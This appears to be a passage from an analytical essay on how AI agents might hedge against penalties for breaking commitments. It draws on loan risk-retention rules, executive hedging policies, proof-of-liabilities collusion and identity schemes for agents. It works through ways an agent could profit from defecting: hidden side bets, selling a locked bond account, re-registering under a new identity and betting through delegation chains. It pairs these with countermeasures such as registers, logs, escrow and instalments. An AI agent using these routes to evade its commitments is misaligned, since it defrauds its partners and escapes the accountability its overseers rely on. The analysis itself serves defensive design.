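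These figures apply to an agent deciding whether to buy a claim. If the agent already holds a claim of 2, perhaps through a policy its owner bought years ago, the premium has been paid and no longer affects its choice, so the chance of seizure has to reach 50% to stop it from defecting.

### Bans and disclosure rules

US regulators have written a detailed ban on hedging for lenders that bundle loans and sell claims on the repayments. Such a lender has little reason to check its borrowers if others bear the losses. *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), a joint rule that six agencies published in the Federal Register, therefore makes the sale's organiser, called the sponsor, keep part of the risk. The retained share works like a posted bond, and a hedge could cancel its effect.

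The current rule, *Allocation of risk retention to an originator* in the eCFR (the US government's online collection of federal regulations), forbids the sponsor and its affiliates to hold any position that reduces the sponsor's exposure to the credit risk of the retained share or the underlying loans, if the position's payments are materially related to that risk. The rule covers affiliates so that an owner can't place the bet through another of its companies. It also forbids the sponsor to borrow against its retained share unless it remains fully liable for what it borrows. Otherwise, the sponsor could keep the cash and leave the lender with the share if the underlying loans went bad. A validator can avoid losses in much the same way by cashing out its stake through synthetic coins.

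The sponsor may still hedge against changes in interest rates and currencies. It may also bet on a broad index if securities of any one class from the deal make up at most 10% of the index and securities from all its deals under the rule make up at most 20%. If a sponsor's retained securities made up 10% of an index, it would have to bet against 1,000 of the index to offset 100 of its own risk, and the other 900 would be a bet against other people's loans.

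For most deals, the ban ends after two years or once about two thirds of the balance has been repaid, whichever is later. For home loans, it lasts five to seven years. A similar ban for AI agents would need to outlast the period in which a breach can still be discovered.

US regulators chose disclosure as their approach to hedging by company insiders. The SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* (2019) implements part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. It requires companies to describe any policy they have on hedging by staff and directors, but not to adopt one. *SEC Adopts Disclosure Rules on Hedging Policies*, by Coleman, Friestedt and Treviño, explains that the rule does not cover specific transactions. The rule therefore lets shareholders learn whether an executive is allowed to hedge, but not whether he has done so.

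*Company Hedging Policies* (Gordon, Bernstein and Lash, 2019) reviewed the first 40 disclosures of companies' hedging policies. All 40 companies prohibited some hedging, and about 62% applied the policy to directors and every employee. The disclosure rule probably didn't cause these policies, because most companies had already banned hedging by top executives. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommends voting against the responsible board members if it finds any hedging of company stock.

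The review counted policies, so it doesn't show how many people obeyed them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a company could ban hedging for everyone but rely on an honour system for junior staff, and they would not expect such a company to disclose that it doesn't check whether they comply. A partner who reads that an AI company forbids its agents to hedge would face the same uncertainty.

Under EU law, financial firms can reduce or take back the bonuses of staff responsible for large losses. A banker could offset that penalty with a private trade or an insurance policy, so member states must make sure that such staff at investment firms don't use personal hedges, or insurance on their pay and liability, to undermine the pay rules. A similar rule applies to banks. It makes sense to include insurance, since a policy that refunds a lost bonus has the same effect as a bet on losing it.

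Regulators could punish the sellers of hedges instead of the buyers. Bisin and colleagues consider fines for investment banks that sell hedges to managers, but doubt that this would work. Managers can have legitimate reasons to hedge, and checking each customer's motives may be impossible or too expensive for a bank.

### Why an empty account proves little

An agent can prove that it holds a position by showing one contract, but to prove that it holds none, it would have to account for every place where a contract could exist. Cryptocurrency exchanges face a similar problem when they try to show customers that they are solvent, because they have to prove that they have enough assets and no hidden debts.

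An exchange can prove what it owns by publishing its blockchain addresses and showing that it controls them. But *LPOR* (2026), a proposal for easier solvency checks, points out that the addresses don't show the exchange's debts, and that it can borrow coins for the day of the check. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) notes that colluding firms could lend each other coins to pass such checks.

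An exchange can prove what it owes by publishing a cryptographic summary of all customer balances, in which each customer can check that their own is included. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes how one dishonest customer can help the exchange hide debt. Suppose an exchange has 80 and owes 50 each to Alice and Bob. It secretly agrees with Alice to list her balance as zero, so it appears to owe only 50 and looks solvent to Bob. In return, Alice gets to withdraw before him, perhaps with a bonus. She takes no risk, because if she loses confidence in the exchange, she can pretend to discover the missing balance and complain that it cheated her.

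Mohamed and Karame propose requiring customers to sign every change to their balance, with signatures that anyone auditing the exchange can check. Alice would then have to sign away her 50, so she could not later pose as a victim. She could still make a private deal, but she would have to trust an insolvent exchange to honour it.

This fix relies on a complete list of customers, each with a registered signature, but nobody has a list of everyone who might sell an agent a hedge. Lawmakers could create something similar by voiding claims that pay out based on an agent's conduct unless both sides enter them in a public register. An agent with a hidden hedge would then have to trust the counterparty to pay, even though that counterparty had agreed to help it break a commitment. A smart contract that holds the payout in advance and releases it automatically would remove the need for trust, so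 the register would work best for claims that pay out through banks and courts.

An AI agent or its owner could let partners check several narrower facts without proving that no hedge exists. A bank could confirm the trades in a particular account, and tamper-resistant logs could record what an agent did. An agent's permissions could also prevent it from trading at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each agent to a person or company with an official digital identity and enforcing limits on what it may do while it runs, so that partners don't have to police it themselves. No EU-wide identity wallet for agents exists yet. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes agent identities and auditable logs as early-stage measures of unknown effectiveness.

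Current practice is far from this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having identities of their own, and that 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, a record of a trade made with it doesn't show which of them placed the bet. The paper also finds no deployed standard for tracing authority through a chain of agents that delegate to one another, and an agent could use such a chain to bet indirectly. Even perfect records would cover only the agents an owner had registered, so the owner could still bet personally or through a relative, as managers can.

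A partner should therefore treat these checks as a way to raise m in the audit formula. Logs and registered accounts make auditors more likely to find a hedge after a breach, even if they are incomplete.

### Penalties that money cannot easily replace

A hedge pays money, so one response is to penalise a breach with a loss that money doesn't directly reverse, such as exclusion from a market. Suppose an agent expects ten more deals like the retailers', each worth 2 more to it than mutual defection. If a breach excludes it from all of them, the agent gains 2 now by defecting and loses 20 later. Even without a bond, a hedge would have to net more than 18 to make the breach worthwhile. Nobody receives what the agent loses, so no bond holder could privately refund it.

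A rival with enough at stake could still pay the agent enough to make up for being excluded. The more common weakness is probably that the agent can return under a new name. If registering again costs 0.5, the agent loses only 0.5 by being excluded, which is less than it gains by defecting.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why sanctions may miss AI agents. A sanction deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision, but agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with stable goals. To establish both kinds of identity, it proposes the "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans own. An A-corp can hold property and be sued, and it acts in law only through a secure digital certificate.

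An A-corp would have assets to lose, and auditors would know whose accounts to inspect. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs running one to guard its money and computing power, because they need these to achieve any goal. Legal penalties would therefore be effective, but a hedge could offset the loss. An agent fined computing power could buy more with the payout from a bet, and its human owner could hold that bet outside the A-corp.

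An agent can also sell the identity it would lose by breaking a commitment. On a blockchain, whoever knows an account's secret key controls the account, so people usually assume that each account has one owner. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that breaks this assumption by keeping the key inside a part of a processor that outsiders cannot read or alter, and letting different people use the account under set rules. An owner can rent out or sell the account, including its locked coins and "soulbound" tokens, which are meant to belong to one person forever, without leaving a direct trace on the blockchain.

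If a retailer's bond is locked in such an account, the agent could sell the right to its return for 2.7 and then defect. The agent would end up with 4.7, and the buyer would lose 2.7. The buyer needs as much foresight as the seller of a hedge, but may not know that the coins are a bond.

Austgen and colleagues point to a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a party knows an account's key and can use it without restrictions. This deters sales of the account, because a buyer isn't safe while the seller still has the key. But an ordinary hedge doesn't require access to the account, so the proof doesn't prevent one.

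### Leaving less for a hedge to pay for

Partners can also redesign the deal so that a breach benefits the agent less and harms its partner less. The technology behind *Liquefaction* can help by preventing an owner from using a key for a set period. An owner could lock itself out of an account until a delivery is complete. No side bet would give it back control, though an attack on the hardware might.

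The natural remedy for the retailers is escrow with simultaneous exchange. Each agent sends its figures to a neutral holder, which releases both files only after both have arrived and passed a check. An agent that sends worthless data then receives nothing useful, so it gets 1 instead of 5, and its partner gets 1 instead of 0. Sending worthless data would be worthwhile only if a hedge netted more than 2, the same threshold as against a program that reads its partner's code. Adding bonds of 3 would raise the threshold to 5.

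Escrow doesn't prevent a breach if false sales figures pass the check, and a program can't easily tell whether sales figures are true. A human or AI judge might do better, but an agent could bribe the judge.

Agents can make defection harder to hedge by splitting an exchange into small steps, which doesn't require a neutral holder. Suppose the retailers keep their bonds of 3 but exchange the figures in 20 weekly files, each worth a twentieth of the total. An agent that sends a worthless file loses its bond, and its partner stops cooperating. Defecting in the last week gains an agent only 0.1, so a hedge would have to net more than 2.9 to make defecting worthwhile, compared with 1 when the agents exchange everything at once. An agent that defected in the first week would also lose the rest of the exchange, so the hedge would have to net more than 4.8.

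Instalments also make the breach less attractive to the most likely seller. The rival retailer that gains 2 if the whole exchange fails would gain only 0.1 if it fails in the last week. In any week, the rival would have to pay the agent at least 2.8 more than it gained. The partner would lose at most 0.15 from a single false file.

Like the small promises in Geffner and colleagues' protocol, this gradual exchange works only when the parties can divide what they trade. Each retailer must also be able to recognise a worthless file before sending the next one, and the full benefit takes weeks longer to arrive. Automated agents could shorten the delay by exchanging files every few seconds, but only if they can check them that fast.

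### What strict rules would cost

Some remedies also burden agents that intend to keep their word. A larger bond makes hedging harder, but when 6.7% of honest agents lose their bonds by mistake, each extra unit of bond costs an honest agent 0.067 units on average. The agreement is worth 2 units more to such an agent than staying out, so it will refuse any bond above about 30 units. A risk-averse agent will refuse even much smaller bonds.

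A blanket ban on hedging can drive away the people it is meant to bind. Gordon and colleagues note that some employees will not buy or keep company shares if they can't hedge them, so a ban covering everyone can leave staff with a smaller stake in the company. Bisin and colleagues add that companies may pay managers in more stock options than are needed to motivate them, because the tax treatment is favourable, and then it makes sense to let managers hedge the excess. A ban on every position connected to an agreement would also stop a lender from buying the modest insurance that made its loan possible in the earlier example.

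Letting an agent insure part of its bond achieves very little. A bond of 3.8 with 0.8 of permitted insurance deters no better than an uninsured bond of 3, and an honest agent that loses its bond by mistake is no better off.

Hedges are worth protecting when their payout doesn't depend on the agent's own conduct, as with a claim that pays when penalties rise among unrelated agents. The rule on retained loan risk already makes this distinction by letting a sponsor bet on a broad index only if its own deals make up a limited share of that index. Partners could similarly let an agent bet on the general penalty rate only if its owner's agents make up less than, say, a tenth of the agents used to calculate that rate.
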